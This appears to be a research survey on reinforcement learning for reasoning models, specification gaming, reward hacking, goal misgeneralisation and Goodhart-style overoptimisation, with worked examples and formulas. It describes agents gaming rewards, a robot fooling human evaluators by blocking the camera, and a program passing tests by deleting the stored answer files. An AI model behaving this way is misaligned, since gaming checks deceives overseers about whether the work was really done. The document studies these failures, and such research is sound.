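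In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models a teacher's worked solutions to only 20 problems before each of three rounds of reinforcement learning. The problems were near the edge of what the model could solve. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the untrained models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The teacher supplied information that the reward did not contain, so the result is better evidence of how to widen coverage than of what reinforcement learning can discover unaided.

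Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, taught versions of a small model to solve artificial arithmetic puzzles by working forwards, backwards or both ways. Reinforcement learning on harder puzzles raised the accuracy of models taught both methods to at least 95%, because they learned which method suited which puzzle. Models taught only one method stalled at about 50% or 60%, and none found the other method. *OMEGA* (2025) also reports near-zero accuracy after training in most tests that required a new strategy.

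Combining known skills seems easier. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found that models trained to reach a target number by arithmetic could build expressions with structures absent from training. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained on linked pairs of problems scored 69% on chains of three, compared with 40% after ordinary RLVR. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that a model needs the component skills before it can combine them. A new combination of familiar skills can be a solution that the model almost never produced before.

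*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (November 2026) describes the question as still open. It suggests that RLVR mostly sharpens a model on familiar tasks but, with long enough training, can expand what it solves on unfamiliar ones. Model size may matter too. *LUMOS* (2026) reports that RLVR seemed to build reasoning ability in smaller models, but that at 32 billion parameters its advantage over supervised fine-tuning was more efficient sampling.

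A language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability, however tiny, so no experiment can show that a solution was impossible before training. It is more useful to test whether the model finds the solution within a practical number of attempts. By that standard, RLVR can add solutions, but the usual training method has more often reduced coverage overall. Most of these tests used models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to the leading systems of 2026.

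### Keeping entropy up

The loss of coverage often comes with entropy collapse, a sharp fall in the randomness of the model's choices. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, saw it early in training in all their runs without a countermeasure. They fitted the relation between entropy H and benchmark performance R with

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

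where a and b are constants. As entropy falls to 0, performance rises to b − a and stops there, because no entropy remains to trade for further improvement.

Strengthening a token that is already likely lowers entropy, while strengthening a rare one raises it. The first effect dominates during training, so entropy falls. Cui and colleagues therefore restrict the tokens that contribute most to this drop, by clipping their updates (Clip-Cov) or by applying a KL penalty to those tokens alone (KL-Cov). verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to running the method, reports that KL-Cov raised average accuracy over seven benchmarks from 45.8% to 52.2% for a 32-billion-parameter model, and from 38.6% to 40.6% for a 7-billion-parameter one.

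Sampling more randomly helps less. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites evidence that raising the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, delays the collapse but doesn't prevent it. Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the untrained model's, but its coverage was still lower.

Higher entropy in a model's wording can even accompany less varied answers. Wu and colleagues found that in ProRL, average entropy per token rose from 0.44 to 0.52 while the entropy of final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66. Some of this loss of variety is desirable, since most of these problems have one correct answer.

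### Rewarding variety and training for pass@k

Another approach rewards variety directly. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes methods that favour answers the model has rarely given, or a wider range of answers within a batch. If a problem has only one correct answer, more variety in final answers means more wrong ones. This variety can still help the search, much as a curiosity bonus does, but a designer who wants varied correct solutions also has to compare the reasoning.

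Developers can also train for pass@k itself. Raising a problem's solve rate p by a small amount raises its pass@k by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times that amount. For k = 256, the multiplier is about 154 at a solve rate of 0.2%, 1.5 at 2%, and nearly zero at 30%. Training for pass@256 would therefore focus almost entirely on the hardest problems. But it only changes how much each problem counts, which does not produce a correct answer when every sampled answer fails. Chen and colleagues cite an argument that pass@k works better as a diagnostic than as a training objective.

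The paper's own method, Bayesian Boundary Gating, estimates this multiplier from the sampled successes and skips problems where it is negligible. It matched or exceeded the untrained model's pass@256 on four benchmarks. The largest gain was on the 2025 AIME, from 53.3% to 63.3%, or only three of 30 problems, and the other three benchmarks changed by less than half a point. The method therefore mostly preserved coverage, and its single-attempt accuracy was lower than GRPO's on all four benchmarks.

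Zhou does almost the opposite with the hardest problems. If the untrained model gets none of eight samples right, the method stops training for reward on that problem and instead penalises the model for drifting from its original answers. This also improved coverage over GRPO, along with pass@1. The two results are compatible if the damage comes mainly from updates on easier problems, which Chen and colleagues reduce and Zhou counteracts. Zhou's method cannot add solutions that the untrained model lacks.

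### New mathematics as evidence

New mathematical results may help settle the dispute, since a model cannot have memorised a solution that nobody had found. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to one open problem at a time, using an open model with about 120 billion parameters. It set new records on several problems, including Erdős's minimum overlap problem, where the best human bound was 0.380927. Each problem cost a few hundred dollars.

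These tasks suit reinforcement learning unusually well. Each valid attempt receives a numerical score, so the model can learn from small improvements long before it sets a record. Only the best attempt matters, even if the model gets worse at everything else, so a record is weak evidence about coverage across many problems.

Search without further training can also find new results. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve improved several mathematical bounds by repeatedly prompting models whose parameters stayed fixed. To measure what reinforcement learning adds, researchers need to run the same search with and without it. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) did so with two models on four open problems, and the versions with reinforcement learning consistently did better. The trained models also made faster progress on problems they had not been trained on. *CURIO* (2026) sets up a similar comparison on six open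 mathematical problems, including a baseline that takes the best of 25,600 attempts from a fixed model.

Even these comparisons isolate only the last stage of training, because the starting models could already reason well. The mathematical discoveries of 2026 came from systems that combined pretraining, reinforcement learning and large-scale search, and one cannot tell from a finished proof how much each contributed or whether training taught the model a new kind of step. If a proof needs 100 correct steps and the model gets each right 90% of the time, it completes the proof about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds more than a third of the time, so training can lead to new proofs just by making familiar steps more reliable.

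## Specification gaming and reward hacking in the classic cases

In the classic cases of specification failure, training found a high-scoring policy that the designers did not want.

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that meets an objective as written without achieving what the designer intended. They compare it to a student copying someone else's homework to get the right answers. By 2020 they had collected about 60 examples from AI research. The term applies to any optimiser. Reward hacking is specification gaming in which the objective is a reinforcement-learning reward or a grader's score, although many researchers use the two terms interchangeably.

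*AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into two overlapping categories. In the first, the reward is flawed, and the designer has to change it. In the second, the reward may be reasonable, but a glitch or omission in the environment lets the agent bypass the challenge, and the designer has to fix the environment. The paper calls the boundary between the categories fuzzy because the reward and the environment together define the task.

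### The boat, the brick and the hand

In the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, players earn points by hitting targets along the route, and none directly for getting round the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on this score, which the researchers assumed would reflect progress in the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them just after they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% more than human players on average, and more than any boat could score by completing the course normally.

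Finishing the race scores fewer points than staying in the lagoon, so the failure was in the specification. Krakovna and colleagues warn that small specification errors matter more as algorithms improve.

The Lego case comes from *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), in which a simulated robot arm learned to stack one brick on another. The arm learned nothing when it was rewarded only for finished stacks, because random movements almost never produced one. The researchers added smaller rewards for steps along the way, a practice called reward shaping. The final version gave up to 0.125 for reaching towards the first brick, between 0.25 and 0.5 for holding it above the table (more as it got closer to the stacking position) and 1 for a completed stack.

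While the researchers were designing these rewards, the arm learned to flip the brick over because the program calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick. According to Krakovna and colleagues, the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, and flipping the brick puts that face on top. If both bricks are the same size, that face ends up about as high as it would in a finished stack. Flipping a brick is also much easier than picking it up and placing it on another.

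The same project had another failure that looks similar but probably had a different cause. The arm picked up the brick but never stacked it, because the per-step reward for grasping would stop before the per-step reward for stacking began. With the final reward values, holding the brick for a whole 150-step episode earns at most 75, while completing the stack by step 50 earns at least 100. If the values were similar at the time, stacking would have earned more, and the arm had settled on holding the brick before it learned to stack.

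Some designers replace the hand-written reward with human judgement. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early use of RLHF, people compared pairs of video clips one to two seconds long, and a reward model learned only from their choices. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that one robot meant to grasp an object instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Evaluators could not easily tell the difference on a flat screen, so the reward model scored the two alike. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge depth.

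A reward model can also go wrong when the evaluators make no mistakes. In one test, the researchers collected comparisons only at the beginning of training, so the reward model learned only part of the true reward. An agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same movements. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

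### A jumping contest in evolutionary search

In evolutionary search, the experimenter writes a fitness function, a score that plays the same role as reward. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers in the field, many of which involve the same kind of failure.

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of blocks, selecting those with the highest average speed over ten simulated seconds. He had hoped they would walk or slither, but they evolved tall, rigid bodies and fell over, which moved them quickly for a moment. Some added a somersault to get farther.

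A later researcher, Krcah, bred similar creatures to jump. The first fitness function was the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached. This usually produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally produced a tall tower that did not move. Krcah then measured the greatest height reached by the block that had started lowest, since a tower cannot raise that block by standing still. Some creatures, built from a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole, now scored almost ten times as well. At the start they kicked the foot of the pole off the ground, fell head first and swung the foot, which was the block that had started lowest, high into the air without jumping.

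Both fitness functions measured something that a good jump produces, but in both cases there was an easier way to produce it. The anecdotes show that gaming occurs under very different search methods, but they cannot show how often, because the researchers chose the best stories from 90 submissions.

### Tampering, misgeneralisation and ordinary bugs

Reward tampering means raising the reward by changing the process that computes or delivers it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish changes to the reward function from changes to the information it receives. Two cases from Lehman and colleagues' collection show how tampering differs from simpler gaming. Both involve GenProg, which repairs faulty software by evolving patches and keeping those that pass the most tests. In one, it made a sorting program return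 an empty list, which the test accepted because an empty list contains nothing out of order. In the other, the test compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and the test then gave perfect scores to that candidate and all the others.

A stricter test would have caught the empty list but not the deleted files. The test needs those files to work, so the experimenters also had to protect them. These two kinds of problem are harder to tell apart when people are part of the grader. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a traffic system rewarded for satisfying its users. The system could give good directions or nudge users towards destinations that are easier to reach, which changes the preferences it is supposed to serve.

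In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is correct but the agent learns the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game that rewards the agent only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers later moved it to random places, the agents still avoided enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

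*CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, training an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. With the coin in a random place, the agent got it in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, so the trained agent probably got most of its coins by running into them along the way. The paper suggests that the trained agent's small advantage came from avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck.

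An agent is gaming its reward if the unwanted behaviour earns high reward, and misgeneralising if it misses the reward it was trained on. The boat in the lagoon earned a high reward, while the CoinRun agent ran past the coin it had been rewarded for reaching in training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that was rewarded for visiting coloured spheres in the right order and learned to follow an expert that knew the order. When the researchers paired it with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following the bot and accumulating penalties, even though it could observe them. They count this as goal misgeneralisation because the agent still moved skilfully around obstacles. When they instead flipped its view upside down, it got stuck, which they count as a loss of capability.

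The remedy is also different, since Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem without changing the reward, by placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels. But whether the original specification was correct depends on what one counts as part of it. Krakovna and colleagues include the choice of training environment, and by that standard, levels with the coin always on the right were a poor specification of "get the coin".

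A software bug leads to specification gaming when a learner can exploit it to score well without doing what the designer wanted. Lehman and colleagues describe a bug that disabled the main motor of a simulated robot arm, which then took five times as long as usual to evolve a way of reaching its target. The arm eventually managed by swinging its elbow so hard that the whole robot turned. This was not specification gaming, because the bug made the task harder and the scores were not misleading.

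### Visible reward and hidden performance

In most of these cases, researchers noticed the problem by watching the agent. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) made it measurable in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small grid-based games with two scores. The agent trains on a visible reward, while a hidden performance function measures what the researchers want. Games where the two functions differ test for specification problems, and the rest test whether the agent copes with another difficulty, such as a changed environment.

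They trained two algorithms for a million steps on each game. One was A2C, the policy-gradient method from the DeceptiCoins experiments. The other was Rainbow, which estimates the value of each action and learns partly from stored experience. In the three games below, both learned to earn a high visible reward but performed poorly on the hidden measure.

| Game | Visible reward | Hidden performance | What the agents learned |
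|---|---|---|---|
| Boat race | 3 for entering an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow | Clockwise progress round the track | Moving back and forth instead of completing laps |
| Tomato watering | Number of tomatoes that look watered | Number of tomatoes actually watered | Standing where a bucket over the agent's head makes every tomato look watered |
| Side effects | 50 for reaching the goal, −1 per step | The same, minus 5 or 10 if a box ends up where the agent cannot move it back | Pushing the box without regard to whether the move was reversible |

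In the boat race, moving back and forth over one arrow earns as much as driving round the track, so the reward gives the agent no reason to complete a lap. Leike and colleagues trace the loophole to the form of the reward. In a safer form of shaping, the designer gives each state s a potential, Φ(s), and rewards only changes in it:

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

With γ = 1, the agent earns the difference in potential when it steps onto a tile and loses the same amount when it steps back, so any route that returns to its starting point earns zero in total. Adding such a reward to an existing one makes the task easier to learn without changing which policy is best. It could guide a boat towards a finish line that carries its own reward. In the gridworld, a full lap also returns to the starting tile, so it would earn nothing unless the state included the number of laps.

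In the side-effects game, each step subtracts 1 from the visible reward, so the shortest route earns the most. The hidden function subtracts 5 if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner, so a short detour scores higher. Neither agent could have learned this from its reward, which doesn't depend on the box's position.

The test may therefore seem unfair, and Leike and colleagues discuss that objection. They expected both algorithms to fail, since neither can work out the hidden function. They also ask how an agent could know that the bucket only changes what it sees and is not a sprinkler that waters every plant. The results show that an agent can get very good at earning its reward without getting better at the intended task. They do not show how common loopholes are in practice, because the researchers deliberately put one in each game.

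Leike and colleagues see another reason to worry more about specification than about robustness. An agent that copes badly with a changed environment loses reward, so it has an incentive to improve. A faulty reward gives the agent no incentive to correct the fault. (In 2026, researchers adapted the gridworlds to text in order to test language models.)

### Hard cases for the definition

Gaming can be obvious when it exploits a glitch in simulated physics. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, with a fitness function that favoured low stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, but they applied a force so large that the number overflowed the computer's memory, and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero. That force would have been disastrous in a real landing. Krakovna and colleagues argue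 that the deeper problem is a false assumption about the world, which can also occur outside a simulator. For example, the designer of a real traffic system might assume that the routing software has no security flaws.

*Back to Basics* (2018) describes an agent that found a glitch in the Atari game Q\*bert. After the agent completed the first level in a particular way, the platforms started to blink, the game did not move on to the next level, and the agent gained points continuously. Lehman and colleagues report that this raised the record from about 24,000 points to nearly a million. Speedrunners, who compete to finish games as quickly as possible, often accept such glitches as fair play.

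Krakovna and colleagues would accept the result as a test of how well an algorithm maximises a score, because in that context it does not matter whether an agent uses a loophole. But the agent failed if the aim was a program that plays Q\*bert as its makers intended. It was also unreliable at maximising the score, since in 22 of 30 evaluation runs the same network could not exploit the bug and got a low score.

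Other surprises are welcome. Researchers evolved fast gaits for a six-legged robot so that it could keep walking after damage, one for each combination of how long each foot touched the ground. They assumed that no gait could work if the feet never touched the ground, but the search found one in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Lehman and colleagues count this as a legitimate solution. If the robot had been carrying a camera on its back, the same gait would have been specification gaming, even with the same score.

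Whether an unexpected solution counts as specification gaming depends on what the designer wanted. Suppose two designers use the same simulator and reward, but only one minds if the robot walks on its elbows. Their robots receive the same reward for the same actions, so training changes both in the same way. Krakovna and colleagues place the flipped brick and AlphaGo's Move 37 on a single spectrum of unexpected solutions and say they have no objective way to separate the good from the bad. Later researchers formally defined when a proxy reward can be hacked, but their definition needs a second function to represent what the designer wants.

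Designers often do not know everything they want until they see a result they dislike. In one experiment, an evolved lens system performed twice as well as the best known designs, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick because nobody had thought to rule that out. A practical test is whether the designer would accept the behaviour after fully understanding it. Watching the behaviour is not always enough to understand it, since the people who judged the grasping robot misjudged the clips they watched.

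### Whether the goal could have been a reward

An obvious response to all these cases is to write a better reward, which assumes that a suitable one exists. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) examines a well-known version of this assumption, Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis. Sutton, a founder of the field, proposed that any goal or purpose can be well described as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. In "Reward is enough" (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton made the related claim that intelligence and all its abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. This second claim is about what an agent can become by pursuing a reward, rather than which goals a reward can describe.

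*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks cannot be described by a Markov reward, which depends only on the current situation and action and ignores how the agent got there. For example, suppose a robot passes two junctions and can turn left or right at each. Its designer accepts two left turns or two right turns, but not one of each. A Markov reward gives each turn at each junction a fixed value, which makes four values. Left-left and right-right together use each value once, and so do left-right and right-left. The two pairs of routes therefore have the same total, so the acceptable routes cannot both score higher than the unacceptable ones.

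The designer can easily solve this problem by including the robot's first turn in the state and rewarding the second turn for matching it. The paper also gives efficient algorithms that determine whether a reward can express a given task and construct one if it can, but they require the designer to know the environment precisely.

Other limits are harder to avoid. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* works out what the hypothesis requires, without confirming or refuting it. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) explain in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that a Markov reward can represent a set of preferences only if those preferences satisfy five axioms. Four are the standard axioms of expected-utility theory, and the fifth concerns time. One of the standard axioms requires that any two outcomes be comparable. This rules out goals that involve values such as happiness and justice, if one believes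 the two can't be measured against each other.

Another axiom rules out some attitudes to risk. In a famous example by the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If u is the value of each outcome in millions, the first preference requires

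$$0.11\,u(1)>0.10\,u(5)+0.01\,u(0)$$

and the second requires the opposite. No reward can represent both. One can reply that such preferences are irrational and that a designer should not want to build them into a machine. Ordinary caution causes less trouble, since a designer can make $5 million worth less than five times as much as $1 million.

*Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) objects to combining several objectives into one number. Silver and his co-authors had argued that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and that methods with several rewards are solutions to special cases. But a weighted sum can miss a compromise the designer would prefer. Suppose one policy scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, another scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 on both. If the weights add to 1, one of the extreme policies always gets at least 5, while the balanced one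 gets 4. A single number can still work here, because a reward based on the lower of the two scores would choose the balanced policy. But the designer has to find the right formula, and if speed and safety build up over an episode, the state must include their running totals.

These limits do little to explain the classic cases. OpenAI could have rewarded the boat for finishing the race quickly. For the Lego task, Krakovna and colleagues suggest also requiring the red brick to be the right way up, with its bottom face aligned with the top of the blue one. In each case a suitable reward existed, but the designers either did not think of it or had no good way to measure it.

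"Reward is enough" is more vulnerable to this practical problem. It describes a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness and must therefore learn to perceive dirt, handle utensils and even persuade children to make less mess. Glukhov (2022), in "Reward is not enough", replies that the robot could also maximise cleanliness by getting rid of the utensils, the pets and the family. He accepts that a designer could add the missing constraints to the reward, but points out that a person would have to think of them and recheck them whenever the household acquired a new pet or a toddler. The example shows that a robot could have all the abilities the paper lists and still use them to do something terrible, though it doesn't refute the claim that maximising reward can produce intelligence.

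A single reward may also train an agent poorly, even when it specifies the goal correctly. A young songbird should get more reward for singing better, but it also needs more encouragement to practise when it sings badly. One immediate reward for the whole brain cannot do both, and songbirds seem to use separate signals for singing and for deciding to practise. A defender of "Reward is enough" can answer that a distant reward, such as finding a mate, encourages both, because practice eventually improves the bird's chances. That is true in principle, but such a distant reward is also sparse, which makes exploration harder.

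The backflip experiment in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* shows how much easier it can be for people to recognise good behaviour than to specify it. The researchers spent two hours writing a reward that made a simulated robot do a backflip. A reward learned from about 900 human comparisons, which took an evaluator less than an hour, produced a more elegant one.

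## Why harder optimisation can make the real result worse

In many cases of gaming, the proxy reward and the intended goal improve together at first, then diverge. This pattern is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. Its popular form is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of exams, which track knowledge well until students have strong reasons to raise their marks in other ways, such as cheating.

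Goodhart's law is easiest to understand as an effect of selection. Training favours options with high proxy scores. An option can score highly because it is good or because its score is inflated, so the highest-scoring options are, on average, worse than their scores suggest.

### Errors in a high score

Suppose the proxy score U of each option is its true value V plus an error X. The two are independent, and both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. If an option scores 4, its true value and its error contribute equally on average, so its expected true value is 2. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a general formula, which for means of zero becomes

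$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid U=u]=u\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

With an error variance of 3 instead of 1, a score of 4 would imply a true value of only 1.

In this model, harder selection still raises the true value of the chosen option, even though the gap between its score and its true value widens. With equal variances, the top scorer among 10 options has an expected score of 2.2 and an expected true value of 1.1. Among 1,000 options, these rise to 4.6 and 2.3.

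That depends on large errors being rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve, because their probability shrinks more slowly than any exponential. If the true value is still normally distributed but the error follows Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is heavy-tailed, an error above 10 occurs about once in 940 options, while a true value above 10 occurs about once in 10^23. An option that scores 10 is therefore almost certainly an ordinary one with a huge error. The expected true value is about 1.0 for an option that scores 4, 0.4 for one that scores 10, and 0.04 for one that scores 100.

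Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. They assume that the proxy's error is independent of the true value and (in a slightly stronger sense) heavy-tailed, and that the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail. Then, as the selection threshold rises, the proxy score can grow without limit while the expected true value of the selected options falls back to the average for all options. If the error's tail instead shrinks faster than any exponential, as a normal distribution's does, and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value also grows without limit.

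It is unclear which case describes real reward models. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, and one model's scores for a chatbot's responses looked roughly normally distributed. This suggests, but does not prove, that the errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues also doubt that error and true value are independent in practice. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped the independence assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They found that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when the goal and the error are both light-tailed. For a light-tailed goal and a heavy-tailed error, they constructed an example of overoptimisation, in which pushing the proxy further makes the true result worse.

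Whether harder optimisation makes the real result worse also depends on how outputs are selected. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) confirms that limiting KL divergence can fail when errors are heavy-tailed, and proves that choosing the best of n samples keeps the growth of the reward under control for a broad family of heavy-tailed distributions. If n is a thousand, for example, an error that occurs once in a trillion samples is unlikely to appear.

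### A rare answer that scores too well

Independent heavy-tailed errors can make selection useless, but to push the true value below average, the largest errors have to go with bad options. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes this as the strong form of Goodhart's law. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models it by treating the reward as a weighted average of an answer's true acceptability and a spurious feature that the preference data happen to reward. Suppose the weights are equal and a model produces three kinds of answer:

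| Answer | Share of samples | True acceptability | Spurious feature | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49.5% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| Weak | 49.5% | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Rare | 1% | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.55 |

The proxy ranks good answers above weak ones, which together make up 99% of the samples. A designer who checked the proxy on 50 random answers would have about a 60% chance of never seeing the rare kind. If the system draws several samples and submits the one with the highest proxy score, expected acceptability rises from 0.60 with one sample to 0.75 with five, then falls to 0.70 with 16, 0.36 with 100 and 0.10 with 500. The expected proxy score rises throughout.

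### Overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured this rise and fall in language models in 2022. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and called its score the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 comparisons, trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of them, and then optimised a language model's responses against each proxy.

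They optimised both by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n responses and the proxy picks one. They related the gold reward R to d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. A larger α means a faster initial gain, and a larger β brings the decline sooner. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

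Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β. Training proxies on more comparisons generally gave a higher gold reward, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar gain, so the same KL value does not mean the same amount of optimisation under both methods.

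Independent normal errors cannot explain the falling half of these curves. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to responses moving away from the kind of text on which the proxy was accurate. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length after longer answers have stopped being better. Their experiment leaves out mistakes by human judges, like those made by the people who judged the grasping robot.

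*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the curves to methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model, and measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the results. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted well here too, but a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The exact form of the curve is therefore less certain than its rise and fall.

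The 2022 experiments did not produce a clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the gain in true reward from M comparisons and a KL budget of K is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where σ is the spread of true rewards and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and contain no information about the rest, so a policy can do little better than pick the best of the relevant ones among those 2M. A KL budget much above ln(pM) adds risk without adding any achievable gain. The logarithm also makes progress slow. If p is close to 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only about 40%.

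They tested how the best gold reward depends on the amount of data, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold reward rose with the square root of ln M, as predicted, although for the smallest proxy ln M itself fitted about as well. They have not yet tested the rule on human preferences or by training a policy.

### When two rewards can never conflict

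Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether an imperfect proxy can be safe to optimise no matter what path the search takes. They call two rewards hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. Moving from π to π′ then raises one return and lowers the other. If the set contains no such pair of policies, the rewards are unhackable. This is trivially true when one of the rewards gives every policy the same return, and it is also true when both rewards rank all policies identically. Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, there are no other unhackable pairs.

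The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. If the robot's policy is a fixed list of rooms, the proxy is unhackable, because a list with a higher proxy score is never worse for the owner. If the robot can also randomise, the proxy becomes hackable. Cleaning only the kitchen every day earns 0 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner, while cleaning only the attic, on half the days, averages 0.5 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy return and halves the true one.

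Expected return is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state. If a policy can vary those frequencies smoothly and the proxy and true rewards rank policies differently, some small adjustment raises the proxy return and leaves the true return unchanged. Combining it with a much smaller adjustment that lowers the true return gives a policy with a higher proxy return and a lower true return.

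Restricting the policies to a finite set can help. As long as at least two of the policies behave differently, the set allows an unhackable pair that is neither trivial nor equivalent. The fixed room lists are one such set. But some proxies are still unsafe. If the proxy rewarded only the attic, a robot that switched from cleaning the other two rooms to cleaning the attic would raise its score and do less for the owner. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal on the proxy, or nearly deterministic, does not help, because those can still vary smoothly. Language models sample their words at random, so the negative result applies to them.

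The result from Skalse and colleagues shows that a harmful change exists, but not that training will make it. They concede that their definition may be too strict. Under it, a dishwashing robot's proxy counts as hackable because the robot could have solved climate change instead, which would have been better by the true reward and worse by the proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a looser definition from Laidlaw and colleagues, who consider only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. They call such a proxy hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse than the reference policy on the true reward. A designer who wants to improve a decent starting policy probably cares more about this looser definition.

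### The geometry of the turning point

Karwowski and colleagues explain why the true return often rises before it falls. Suppose a robot repeatedly chooses between vacuuming, dusting and idling. The true rewards are 1, 2 and 0, and the proxy rewards are 2, 1 and 0. The robot starts by choosing at random, and training changes its choices in the direction that raises the proxy fastest:

| Stage | Vacuuming | Dusting | Idling | Proxy reward | True reward |
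|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| No idling left | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| End | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

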